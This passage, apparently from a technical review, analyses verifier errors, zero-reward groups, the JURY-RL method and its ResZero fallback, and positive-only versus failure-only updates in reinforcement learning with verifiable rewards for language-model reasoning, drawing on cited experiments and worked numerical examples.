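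Gaps of this kind are fairly easy to find before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured what share of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. This share predicted which tasks would produce false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Fixing the tests for the worst 18 tasks would remove about half of the false positives.

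### How often accepted answers are wrong

Some verifiers, such as the few sample tests that programming contests publish, can refute an answer but not prove it correct. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured how often such verifiers accept wrong answers from two untrained Qwen3 models. The table gives their figures for Qwen3-4B, with J calculated from them:

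| Benchmark and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are wrong | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, public tests | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.91 |
| LiveCodeBench, public tests | 10.8% | 24.0% | 0.89 |
| TACO, public tests | 12.1% | 64.5% | 0.88 |
| ZebraLogic, checks of format and basic constraints | 65.2% | 73.0% | 0.35 |
| OlympiadBench, the model checking its own solutions | 87.5% | 46.3% | 0.12 |

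For Qwen3-8B, the share of accepted answers that were wrong ranged from 19.7% on CodeContests to 77.5% on ZebraLogic.

The public tests have almost the same J on all three programming benchmarks, but on TACO nearly two-thirds of the programs they accept are wrong. This share is higher on TACO because its problems are harder for the model. Only about 6% of the model's TACO programs were correct, judging by these figures. Out of 1,000 programs, the tests would accept all 62 correct ones and about 113 of the 938 wrong ones. Most of the examples in a positive-only update would then be wrong programs, even though the tests reject 88% of wrong programs.

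The model that checked its own mathematics solved about half of the problems but caught only 12.5% of its wrong solutions. By these figures, 49.5% of all its solutions were wrong, compared with 46.3% of those it accepted. Its rejections were reliable, with 95.8% of the rejected solutions being wrong, so Xu and colleagues train only on rejected answers.

Programs that compare an answer with an answer key usually err by rejecting correct answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, such programs have a precision of at least 99% in mathematics but reject 7% to 14% of correct answers, often because the answer has an unexpected format. In one of the studies they cite, a language model judging MATH-500 solutions accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones, which gives a J of about 0.50.

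### Verifiers that share the model's errors

A policy that checks its own answers may approve its own mistakes. It can then have a good average J as a verifier and still accept exactly the wrong answers that win the majority vote.

Training the verifier on majority answers can make this worse. Suppose its training examples label every majority answer as correct and every other answer as wrong. If the verifier learned these labels perfectly, it would accept every majority answer, and J for the proposed answer would fall back to 0. The gate would always open, and training would be the same as with the consensus reward. Before that point, training creates a feedback loop in which the verifier learns to accept a popular wrong answer, the model is rewarded for giving it, and the answer becomes more popular.

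The loop does not always make the verifier worse. The self-judging policy in Pan and colleagues' *CoVerRL* learned from majority answers, and its J rose from about 0.17 to 0.45. This may be because correct majority answers share features, such as sound algebra, while wrong ones fail in different ways. A verifier that learns the shared features can then reject some of the wrong majorities in its own training data. *CoVerRL* also relied on balanced training examples to keep the verifier from rejecting almost everything.

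*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* uses confidence-conditioned verification, which checks answers only when agreement among the rollouts is low. Training can therefore still reinforce wrong answers when agreement is high. One way to detect these mistakes would be to check a random sample of high-agreement answers with an outside verifier.

Using a different language model as the verifier may not be enough. Zhang asked two strong models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, to tell correct programs from wrong ones that had passed the original MBPP tests. Zhang measured the chance that a judge scores a random correct program above a random wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The two judges reached 0.89 and 0.79 on programs from the small Qwen model, but only 0.62 and 0.64 on their own programs.

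When the judges swapped programs, neither did clearly better on the other's work than on its own, so this may not be a blind spot for their own mistakes. All four combinations scored between 0.59 and 0.64. Stronger models' errors may instead be harder for any judge to spot. This finding is tentative because it comes from only two judges and one benchmark, but Gupta and Joshi cite a similar one. As the model producing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers that a verifier without an answer key rejected fell from 68% to 17%. They also report that nine leading judging models made such similar errors that together they were worth only about two independent votes.

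A small number of trusted answers can stop the feedback loop if they cover the right problems. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, labeling 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random.

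## What happens when unverified answers earn zero

When a group's majority answer is unverified, the cautious option is to give every rollout in the group a reward of zero. Under GRPO, a group whose rewards are all zero adds nothing to the update, so it doesn't reinforce a wrong answer. However, its eight solutions took as much compute to generate as those of any other group.

In a run of JURY-RL with Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues found that Lean did not accept the majority answer in 47.0% of groups at the start, 40.0% at checkpoint 100, 33.8% at checkpoint 200 and 29.3% at checkpoint 400. The run used a fallback reward for these groups. With a reward of zero, nearly half of the early groups would have contributed nothing to training, in addition to those where all eight rollouts gave the same verified answer.

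A gate on the majority answer rewards a correct answer only if that answer wins the vote and the prover finds a proof. The groups that still contribute to training therefore come disproportionately from problems that the model and the verifier already handle. A correct minority answer earns nothing, and will earn nothing the next time the problem comes up unless updates from other problems have changed the vote.

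### How common all-zero groups are

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* notes that when the verifier checks every rollout, a group of G rollouts contains no success with probability (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that a single rollout succeeds. For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, that probability is 92% with 8 rollouts and 53% with 64. Checking only the majority answer benefits less from larger groups, because extra votes make a wrong majority more stable.

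All-zero groups are common even with an answer key. Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with 16 rollouts per problem. No rollout was correct in about 45% of groups early in training and about 35% at the end. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that 58.8% of groups had no variation in reward in a run on the MATH dataset with groups of eight, rising from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. But that count includes groups in which every rollout was correct, and these become more common as a model improves.

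Some problems earn no reward for a long time. *VeriGate* (2026) found that many problems still earned none after a full pass of GRPO training. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a run on 64,000 problems with eight rollouts each produced no correct attempts at many of them for long stretches, especially with a weaker model. Other problems start to earn reward because training on different problems improves the model, which would explain why the share of unverified groups fell in the JURY-RL run.

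When every answer in a group earns zero, training can still change the model slightly, because any penalty for drifting from the reference model still applies and no reward offsets it. *VeriGate* warns that this may make the model unlearn progress on hard problems. Chen and colleagues use such a penalty with a small weight of 0.005, while Pan and colleagues avoid the issue by removing unverified problems from training.

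### Zero reward compared with plain voting

The JURY-RL experiments are the most direct test of a positive-only reward. Chen and colleagues trained three models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, on 7,500 problems from the MATH training set. They made six passes over the data, using 128 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. They tested the models on nine benchmarks: five in mathematics, two in programming, one in following instructions and one in general knowledge.

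The ablation kept the Lean gate and changed only the reward for groups whose majority answer the gate did not accept. The options were zero, a reward for a randomly chosen answer, a reward for the majority answer anyway, and the paper's fallback, ResZero. The table gives the average score over all nine benchmarks and the average pass@k over the five mathematics benchmarks, where k is 16 for AIME, 8 for AMC and 4 for the other two.

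| Reward rule | Qwen3-1.7B: average | Qwen3-1.7B: pass@k | Llama-3.2-3B: average | Llama-3.2-3B: pass@k | Qwen2.5-7B: average | Qwen2.5-7B: pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.95 | 49.59 | 28.01 | 46.26 | 29.48 | 56.77 |
| Plain majority voting | 32.64 | 52.51 | 30.92 | 42.20 | 41.42 | 61.52 |
| Gate, otherwise zero | 33.48 | 47.97 | 30.63 | 44.31 | 43.23 | 61.39 |
| Gate, otherwise random answer | 30.14 | 50.25 | 27.80 | 45.58 | 37.03 | 57.42 |
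| Gate, otherwise majority answer | 28.26 | 30.85 | 30.55 | 43.31 | 34.16 | 34.62 |
| Gate, otherwise ResZero | 35.40 | 59.41 | 31.85 | 48.48 | 43.90 | 64.04 |
| Answer key | 35.56 | 55.36 | 31.53 | 45.46 | 43.90 | 62.48 |

Compared with plain voting, the gate with zero reward changed the average score by +0.8, −0.3 and +1.8 points. The published 95% intervals for single benchmarks are often ±2 or 3 points. If the errors on the nine benchmarks are independent, the intervals for these three average differences are about ±0.6, ±0.8 and ±0.8 points. Both gains are therefore slightly larger than the noise from testing. But each rule seems to have had only one training run, and the intervals do not cover variation between runs.

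The largest gain also depends heavily on one small test. On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-7B scored 10.2% with the gate and 4.2% with plain voting, a difference of about two problems out of 30. That difference accounts for more than a third of the model's total gain across the nine benchmarks.

Pass@k results are mixed, with differences of −4.5, +2.1 and −0.1 points. The drop for Qwen3-1.7B-Base is probably not just noise from small tests, because it also appears on the 500 problems of MATH-500, where pass@4 was 70.2% with the gate, 77.2% with plain voting and 72.0% before training.

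A better reward had little room to help, since even rewarding answers against an answer key beat plain voting by only 2.9, 0.6 and 2.5 points on average. By the earlier estimate, the Lean gate removed about five-sixths of the false positives at the start of training, but with a zero fallback it also left nearly half of the groups without a training signal. In the ablation, the net effect was a small benefit at best.

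A second comparison also showed no early advantage. Shen and colleagues tested a version of TRUER that checks only the majority answer and gives the group zero reward if the check fails. After 15 of 90 updates on MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had a pass@1 of 57.9% with this rule and 58.5% with the consensus reward.

### Identical rewards with different scores

One row of the ablation raises doubts about how far to trust the others. If the gate rewards the majority answer when Lean accepts it, and the fallback rewards the majority answer when Lean does not, the verdict makes no difference. The earlier formula for the gate becomes

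r_i = δ · 1[a_i = â] + (1 − δ) · 1[a_i = â] = 1[a_i = â]

which is the plain consensus reward. Yet the two versions scored 28.26 and 32.64 on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 30.55 and 30.92 on Llama, and 34.16 and 41.42 on Qwen2.5-7B.

The lower-scoring Qwen2.5-7B model did poorly mainly on hard mathematics. It solved none of the 60 AIME problems in 16 attempts at each, and it scored 14.8% on AMC, compared with 38.7% for the model trained by plain voting. Both models scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and the lower-scoring model was ahead by 2.6 points on one of the programming tests.

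Chen and colleagues notice the gap and conclude that rewarding an unverified majority speeds up collapse even after verification has failed. But this can't explain the gap, because plain voting rewards the same unverified majorities. They do not mention that the two rewards are the same, and their ICML 2026 abstract does not address the discrepancy.

One run may have collapsed by the time it was tested, while the other had not. He and colleagues found that rewards based on a model's own outputs consistently raise performance for a while and then lower it, so a small difference in timing could produce a large difference in score. But they found that the timing of the drop depends mainly on the starting model, which was the same in both runs. The two versions may instead have differed in their code, how they broke ties or which checkpoint was tested.

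If the gap comes from variation between runs, the same reward can produce scores 4.4 points apart on one model and 7.3 points apart on another, both far larger than the gate's apparent gains over plain voting. Runs that do not collapse probably vary much less. When Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on AMC23 with three random seeds, pass@1 ranged from 54.8% to 56.1% with the consensus reward and from 59.4% to 61.0% with TRUER. TRUER's lead still varied by 2.5 points between seeds, so a difference of one or two points between single runs is weak evidence.

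The discrepancy could also mean that the gate is more useful than the direct comparison suggests. The gate with zero reward beat the lower-scoring voting runs by 5.2, 0.1 and 9.1 points. It might mainly prevent an occasional collapse and have little effect on runs that would have gone well anyway. Testing this would take several runs of each rule.

### How ResZero rewards other answers

Chen and colleagues designed ResZero, short for "Residual-Zero", to keep unverified groups useful. It takes reward away from the unverified majority and distributes it among the other answers according to how often they occur.

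Let α be the majority answer's share of the group. For each rollout outside the majority, let z_i be the share of the other non-majority rollouts that gave the same answer, and let z̄ be the average of these values. The rewards are

majority rollouts: r_i = −cα + cα²

all other rollouts: r_i = α(z_i − z̄) + cα²

The constant c sets the penalty on the majority, and the term cα² makes the rewards add up to zero. In the experiments, c was 0.01.

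In the earlier group of eight, the answers were 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 9, 20 and 31. The majority answer, 12, has a share of 3/8. For each rollout that ended in 15, one of the other four non-majority rollouts agrees, so z_i is 0.25. For 9, 20 and 31 it is zero, and the average over all five is 0.1. If Lean does not accept 12, the rewards and GRPO advantages are:

| Final answer | Rollouts | ResZero reward | Advantage of each rollout |
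|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (unverified majority) | 3 | −0.002 | −0.06 |
| 15 (runner-up) | 2 | +0.058 | +1.59 |
| 9, 20, 31 | 3 | −0.036 | −0.99 |

The rewards are tiny, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which turns them into full-sized advantages. The runner-up gets nearly all the positive advantage, and the answers that occur once get nearly all the negative advantage. The majority answer, which the method is meant to correct, is almost unaffected.

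Chen and colleagues give an example in which four rollouts share the unverified majority answer, three share another answer and one stands alone. With c = 0.01, ResZero gives these answers advantages of −0.02, +0.84 and −2.42 respectively. The runner-up is correct in this example, but ResZero would treat a wrong runner-up the same way. If the lone answer were correct, it would receive by far the strongest penalty in the group.

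They also describe ResZero as adaptive, because α multiplies the rewards and should make the correction stronger when more rollouts agree on an unverified answer. Under GRPO this multiplier has no effect, because it scales every reward in the group equally and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

### How often ResZero rewards a wrong answer

Chen and colleagues report that 78% to 85% of groups with a wrong majority contain no correct rollout, so in most of these groups, any answer ResZero rewards is wrong.

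Combining this with the earlier estimates of Lean's accuracy gives a rough estimate of how often every answer outside the majority was wrong. At the start of training, Lean did not accept the majority in 47.0% of groups. In about 35% of all groups, the rejected majority was wrong and no other rollout was correct. In another 6%, the majority was correct but unproved, so every other answer was wrong. These two cases make up about seven-eighths of the groups that ResZero handled, and the proportion is similar at checkpoint 400.

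The gate itself rewarded a wrong answer in an estimated 8% of groups. Together, the two sources may have led JURY-RL to reinforce a wrong answer in up to 49% of groups at the start and up to 37% at checkpoint 400. The corresponding limits for the consensus reward are about the same at the start and 32% at checkpoint 400. These are upper limits because a unanimous group produces no update under either rule. JURY-RL's good results therefore do not show that a model learns better when only verified answers earn positive reward.

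### What happens when c is zero

Setting c to 0 in ResZero's formula removes the penalty on the majority but keeps the term α(z_i − z̄). In the group above, the advantages would be 0 for the majority, +1.55 for the runner-up and −1.03 for the rest, almost the same as with c = 0.01. The formula therefore does not support Chen and colleagues' statement that ResZero "effectively degenerates to a zero-reward fallback" when c is 0.

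The claim does hold when six or seven of the eight rollouts agree. The remaining one or two always have the same z_i, so α(z_i − z̄) is zero and only the terms with c are left. If c is 0, every rollout in the group gets zero. If c is positive and six rollouts agree, GRPO magnifies the small penalty into an advantage of −0.58 for each majority rollout and +1.73 for each of the other two. When seven agree, the advantages are −0.38 and +2.65. These values are the same for any positive c and have the opposite sign to the advantages that the consensus reward gives.

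This may explain why, in the experiments, the number of different answers per problem fell sharply with c = 0 but stayed high with every positive value tested. In groups that are close to unanimous, the size of c hardly matters as long as it is positive, but when c is zero, nothing opposes the majority. Another possible explanation is that the training code differs from the published formula. Neither the paper nor the conference abstract resolves this.

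The reversal can reinforce wrong answers. If seven of eight rollouts give a correct answer that Lean fails to prove, the one wrong rollout receives the largest advantage possible in a group of that size.

### Why ResZero may work anyway

Despite these flaws, ResZero had the highest average score of the four fallbacks on all three models. It beat the zero fallback by 1.9, 1.2 and 0.7 points in average score and by 11.4, 4.2 and 2.7 points in pass@k. Variation between training runs could explain the gains in average score. The pass@k gains are larger and all positive, and ResZero's pass@k was also higher than that of training with an answer key on all three models.

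The claim that JURY-RL beats training with the answer key is less secure for ordinary accuracy. Chen and colleagues report that JURY-RL's average pass@1 in mathematics was 1.5 points higher on Qwen2.5-7B. But their main results table, which averages several attempts per problem, implies that it was 1.5 points lower over the same five benchmarks, at 46.9% compared with 48.4%.

Keeping more groups in the update may explain some of ResZero's gains, but it can't explain all of them. Rewarding a random answer also keeps more groups, yet it scored 2.8 to 6.2 points below the zero fallback on average.

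A more plausible reason is that ResZero stops any one unverified answer from dominating. A wrong majority answer can keep gaining probability under the consensus reward, but a wrong runner-up under ResZero gains it only until it becomes the majority and Lean checks it. If the check fails, ResZero starts favouring other answers. The same process can help a correct runner-up, such as 15 in the example, win a later vote, pass the check and earn a verified reward. During training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base kept producing many different answers per problem with JURY-RL, but quickly converged on one with plain voting.

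The ablation can't separate this effect from the benefit of the proofs, because no run used ResZero without a verifier. If such a run performed almost as well, most of the improvement would come from discouraging agreement.

Chen and colleagues also compared JURY-RL with TTRL when training on the test questions themselves. With Qwen2.5-7B, the consensus reward first raised accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC and then lowered it to below the starting level, while JURY-RL kept improving. On MATH-500 and GSM8K the two methods stayed close. With Qwen2.5-14B, the final results were:

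| Benchmark | TTRL pass@1 | JURY-RL pass@1 | TTRL pass@k | JURY-RL pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10.00 | 16.67 | 20.00 | 26.67 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.33 | 10.00 | 23.33 | 30.00 |
| AMC | 44.58 | 46.99 | 62.65 | 73.49 |
| GSM8K | 94.62 | 94.54 | 95.53 | 96.74 |
| MATH-500 | 78.60 | 80.60 | 85.40 | 85.80 |
| Average | 46.23 | 49.76 | 57.38 | 62.54 |

JURY-RL's average pass@1 gain of 3.5 points is less substantial than it looks, because three-quarters of it comes from the two AIME tests, where its lead amounts to two problems out of 30 on each. The smoother training curves are better evidence than this gain that JURY-RL avoids the late decline seen with the consensus reward.

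### Why verifier recall seemed not to matter

Chen and colleagues found similar final accuracy on 5,000 held-out MATH problems across verifier recall levels from about 30% to nearly 90%, even though missing many correct answers should slow learning when unverified answers earn zero. They varied recall by allowing between one and 16 proof attempts per answer, while precision stayed near 85%.

The experiment shows only that the full system, with ResZero, tolerated a large loss of recall. Precision hardly changed, so the experiment can't establish the paper's conclusion that high precision is the main requirement for successful training.

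The result provides little evidence about a positive-only reward, because low recall sends more groups to ResZero. If 50.9% of majority answers are correct, a verifier with 30% recall and 85% precision accepts only 18% of majority answers, so ResZero sets the reward in the other 82% of groups. If unverified answers had earned zero, those groups would have contributed nothing. Training went equally well, which suggests that ResZero produced much of the improvement or that this model improves under many different rewards.

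Checking more answers also made little difference. Qwen2.5-7B reached about 72% on the same held-out problems whether Chen and colleagues had Lean check only the majority answer or the two or three most common answers in each group. This test also used the full system, so it does not show how much the extra checks would help if unverified groups earned zero.

### Other ways to use all-zero groups

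The simplest remedy is to discard groups with no variation in reward and sample new ones. Bay and Yearick compared this with ordinary GRPO in a simulation of 6,000 problems, each reduced to a single adjustable chance of success. Learning was fastest with resampling, but it needed 3.5 times as many samples. With a proof-based gate, each new group could also require a new proof search. If the model consistently tends to give a particular wrong answer, that answer will probably be the majority in the new group too.

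Other methods give hard problems more rollouts or more weight before those problems stop producing a training signal. Yao and colleagues assign more rollouts to some problems than others, based on how often the verifier accepts an answer and how large the resulting gradients are. This made training two to four times faster than standard RAFT. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* gives rare successes more weight and reports that its method kept finding at least one correct rollout on a larger share of problems than GRPO did. Liao and colleagues' weighted vote avoids all-zero groups.

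Feng and colleagues instead extract a signal from the failures. Their method, LENS (Likelihood Estimation with Negative Samples), penalises wrong rollouts more when the model was more confident in them. Confidence here is q_i, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the rollout's tokens. In a group of G rollouts with no success, the reward is

r_i = −(1/G) × q_i / (2q_max − q_i)

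where q_max is the highest confidence in the group. With 16 rollouts, the most confident one gets −1/16. If its confidence is 0.9, a rollout with a confidence of 0.6 gets half that penalty. The method then subtracts the group's mean, so the least confident wrong rollouts end up with positive advantages. Like ResZero, LENS moves probability from favoured wrong answers to less favoured ones, but it relies on the model's confidence where ResZero counts votes.

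LENS improved results on both models tested. Averaged over two runs, pass@1 on the MATH test set rose from 54.1% to 56.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 67.1% to 68.6% for Qwen-2.5-3B. Pass@16 rose by 2.6 and 1.8 points. In a separate ablation with Llama, Feng and colleagues applied the new reward only to groups with no correct rollout. Pass@1 was 58.1%, compared with 56.9% for GRPO and 58.6% for the full method.

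This suggests that all-zero groups contain usable information, but the effect is surprisingly large. After the division by 16 and a further weight of 0.25, advantages in an all-wrong group are at most 1/64, whereas those in mixed groups are typically close to 1. The ablation used one training run per version, so the 1.3-point gain could be partly chance.

LENS also depends on knowing that every answer in the group is wrong, which an answer key guarantees. If Lean has only failed to verify the answers, the most confident one may be correct but lack a proof, and LENS would penalize it the most.

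## Why training only on successes can narrow the range of solutions

Training only on successes can narrow a model's range of solutions even when the verifier makes no mistakes, as we assume here. Reinforcing one success takes probability away from the model's other possible outputs, including correct solutions it didn't sample.

### One update on three solution routes

Suppose a model approaches a problem by one of three routes. Routes A and B lead to the correct answer and route C to a wrong one. The model picks them with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%, which a softmax computes from three adjustable scores. Reinforcing a sampled route with a weight of +1 raises its score by one minus its probability and lowers every other route's score by that route's own probability. A weight of −1 reverses all the signs. With a step size of 1, a single update has these effects:

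| Update | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Reinforce a sampled A | 62.8% | 14.1% | 23.1% |
| Reinforce a sampled B | 27.3% | 45.4% | 27.3% |
| Penalise a sampled C | 56.3% | 23.0% | 20.7% |

Reinforcing A makes B less likely, although B is also correct. The model then samples A more often, and a second success with A would lower B's probability to 10.1%.

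Penalising failures protects common alternatives better than rare ones. Penalising C makes both correct routes, A and B, more likely, but it raises their scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so the ratio of A to B grows from 2 to 2.4. A rare correct route can lose probability. If the three routes start at 70%, 5% and 25%, penalising C lowers B from 5% to 3.3% because A's score rises much more.

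Losing B does no harm on this problem as long as A keeps working. The harm comes on other problems that only B can solve, because the same parameters determine which methods the model tends to use on all of them. The reward does nothing to bring B back because, as *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, the usual training objective does not depend on how a model divides its probability among correct answers.

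### The original experiments

The main evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with eight rollouts per problem. One version learned only from correct rollouts, with a weight of +1, and another only from wrong ones, with a weight of −1. A third used both but reduced the weight of correct rollouts to 0.1. They then sampled 256 answers to each test problem:

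| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 | AMC23 pass@1 | AMC23 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Weighted mix | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |

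Training only on successes raised pass@1 on all three tests but lowered pass@256 below that of the untrained model. On MATH, the trained model was already behind at four attempts per problem, solving 81.6% against 83.7%. Training only on failures raised pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points without reinforcing any correct answers, and it did not lower pass@256 on any test. The MATH results are the strongest evidence, because the loss at pass@256 from training only on successes amounts to one problem on AIME and three on AMC23.

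A second experiment used Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without reasoning at length first. Zhu and colleagues trained it with reasoning switched off to see whether training could bring out an ability the model already had. Failure-only training raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scored with reasoning switched on, and GRPO reached 93.9%. Positive-only training brought no improvement and clearly lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23.

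Zhu and colleagues also tracked entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell quickly in the model trained only on successes and stayed near its starting level in the model trained only on failures. But after hundreds of updates, the failure-only model's performance declined noticeably, while that of the model trained on the weighted mix did not.

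Two months earlier, Xiong and colleagues had seen a similar loss of entropy with RAFT++, their positive-only method. They trained on about 860,000 mathematics problems, with four rollouts per problem. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. With both Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO, and progress slowed once entropy had settled at a low level. They conclude that the model had stopped exploring different lines of reasoning.

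GRPO's final average accuracy was only 0.2 points higher than RAFT++'s with the Qwen model and 0.8 points higher with the Llama model (28.4% against 27.6%). These figures measure single attempts, not whether RAFT++ lost problems that GRPO could still solve with many attempts.

### Tests on other models

Training only on failures turned out to be less reliable than the first results suggested. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models with a different set of training problems. Their reference method was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips groups of answers that all received the same reward and lets token probabilities rise further in one step.

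Training on only successful or only failed rollouts improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though less than training on both. Failure-only training kept its pass@32 about level with DAPO's. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions, lost accuracy with either kind alone. Qwen3-8B-Base, trained only on successes, gave shorter and shorter responses until it guessed answers without any working. Trained only on failures, it eventually produced garbled text. Failure-only training penalizes wrong responses, and if it keeps moving probability away from the model's likely tokens, some of that probability ends up on nonsense.

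These runs also reused each batch of rollouts more heavily, which may have made both one-sided methods less stable. The batch sizes imply 16 updates per batch, compared with four in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Tang and colleagues found that failures widened the gap between the probabilities computed by the sampling and training software, a known cause of collapse.

Training on both successes and failures worked better, but the best balance is uncertain. When Tang and colleagues varied the weights on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, giving successes half the weight of failures produced the best validation results. Zhu and colleagues' mix used a weight of 0.1 and beat DAPO on all three models, by 0.8 to 1.2 points on average over five benchmarks. Those margins are modest. Tang and colleagues also chose which checkpoint to report by its score on the same benchmarks.

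The closest rerun of the original setup is in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 passes. REINFORCE with equal weights for successes and failures lowered pass@256 by 9.8 points on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, and by 8.5 points on MinervaMath, a set of quantitative science problems. The weighted mix, which puts more weight on failures, reduced the narrowing but did not prevent it, with losses of about 4 to 5 points on OlympiadBench and 3 points on MinervaMath. The study had no positive-only run, so it supports only part of the original finding.

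In another, more direct test, Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained separate models on only those groups in which a given number of the eight rollouts were correct. Training on groups with no correct rollout raised pass@256 above the untrained model's on both difficult benchmarks, while groups with more successes tended to produce larger declines. They attribute the declines to wasted training on problems the model can already solve. If a model has a 1-in-8 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts, so further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256.

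But the experiment varied both the difficulty of the problems and whether the model trained on successful or failed rollouts, so either or both could explain the results. With rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, the model learns only from failures when all eight rollouts in a group fail, and only from successes when all eight succeed.

*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) adds failed attempts for problems that a model already solves every time. Over three training runs each, Qwen3-1.7B's average score was 32.0% with this method and 29.4% with GRPO. Supervised training on correct solutions did not consistently beat GRPO. On MATH, it corrected 25 wrong answers but made 25 right ones wrong. On AIME 2024, it corrected 33 and made 67 wrong.

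Training on successes can also preserve variety if the software controls which ones the model learns from. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-3B produced fewer distinct kinds of correct solution after training than before in 14 of 15 comparisons. Storing past successes and replaying each kind with equal weight helped. On graph problems, equal weighting recovered about 0.6 extra kinds of solution per problem and raised pass@8 by 6.6 points. In the three-route example, this would mean replaying B as often as A, even though the model samples A twice as often. The narrowing therefore seems to come partly from reinforcing successes in proportion to how common they already are.

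### Why equal averages can produce different models

Positive-only and failure-only updates are identical on average over the policy's own rollouts, yet they produce very different models. The differences must come from something other than the average update.

Sampling adds more noise when training on successes than on failures, even though both change the gap between the scores of A and B by +0.08 on average. Reinforcing A changes the gap by +0.8 and reinforcing B changes it by −1.2, so updates on successes push it back and forth. Penalising C changes it by +0.2, so updates on failures move it in small, steady steps.

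The contrast is greatest once the model always solves the problem. Suppose it uses A and B with 50% probability each and no longer uses C. A failure-only update then does nothing because there are no failures to penalise, and GRPO gives every rollout zero advantage. A positive-only update with fixed weights still changes the probabilities. One success with A raises A to 73%, which makes another success with A more likely. The average score change is zero, but over many updates, chance leads the model to strongly favour one route most of the time.

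*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed a related effect in a much simpler setting, where a program chose among three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0. It compared two baselines that gave equally noisy updates with the same average. With the lower baseline, the program quickly settled on one option, which in some runs was the one worth 0.7. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached the best option. A low baseline reinforces most choices simply because the program made them, while a high baseline makes the program less likely to repeat them.

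The baseline is 0 for positive-only training, 1 for failure-only training, and about 0.91 for Zhu and colleagues' mix. A positive-only update gives wrong answers no weight, so this kind of noise can commit the model to one of several correct routes but not to a wrong answer. Chung and colleagues used a handful of options and a different form of policy gradient, so their result shows that the effect is possible but doesn't show that it is large in a language model.

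The most relevant test in a language model found almost no effect. In *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B for five steps with an advantage of +1 for every rollout, and again with −1. Half the difference between the two runs estimates the effect of shifting every advantage by 1, which is the difference between positive-only and failure-only training. With exact sampling and one update per batch, the shift changed entropy by 0.001, from a starting value of about 0.30. Five steps may be too few for random drift to build up, but the result makes noise a less likely explanation for a rapid fall in entropy.

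**Truncated sampling.** When the software never sampled the least likely tokens, the same shift lowered entropy by 0.079, about a quarter of its starting value. Many programs can discard these tokens to avoid nonsense, but the update may still treat the rollouts as samples from the full distribution. A discarded token can never appear in a rollout, so positive weights keep lowering its probability and negative weights keep raising it. Wang, Steeves and Liu prove that a positive shift initially lowers entropy and a negative one initially raises it for any sampler that favours likely tokens in this way.

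They also confirmed this in training runs on models with two and nine billion parameters, which makes truncation the best-tested of these explanations. But truncation may not explain the original experiments. Zhu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 during training, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and they describe using truncation only in their tests. Wang, Steeves and Liu found an uncorrected mismatch in 7 of the 55 training recipes that disclosed their sampling method.

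When the software reuses a batch for repeated updates, clipping stops raising the probability of rewarded tokens at an upper limit and stops lowering the probability of penalised tokens at a lower limit. According to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), clipping at the upper limit lowers entropy, while clipping at the lower limit raises it. This predicts the pattern Zhu and colleagues observed with clipped updates.

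When Xiong and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 for RAFT++ on the Llama model, entropy became more stable and accuracy improved later in training. This partly supports the idea that clipping caused the original decline, but does not prove it, because a looser limit also allows larger updates.

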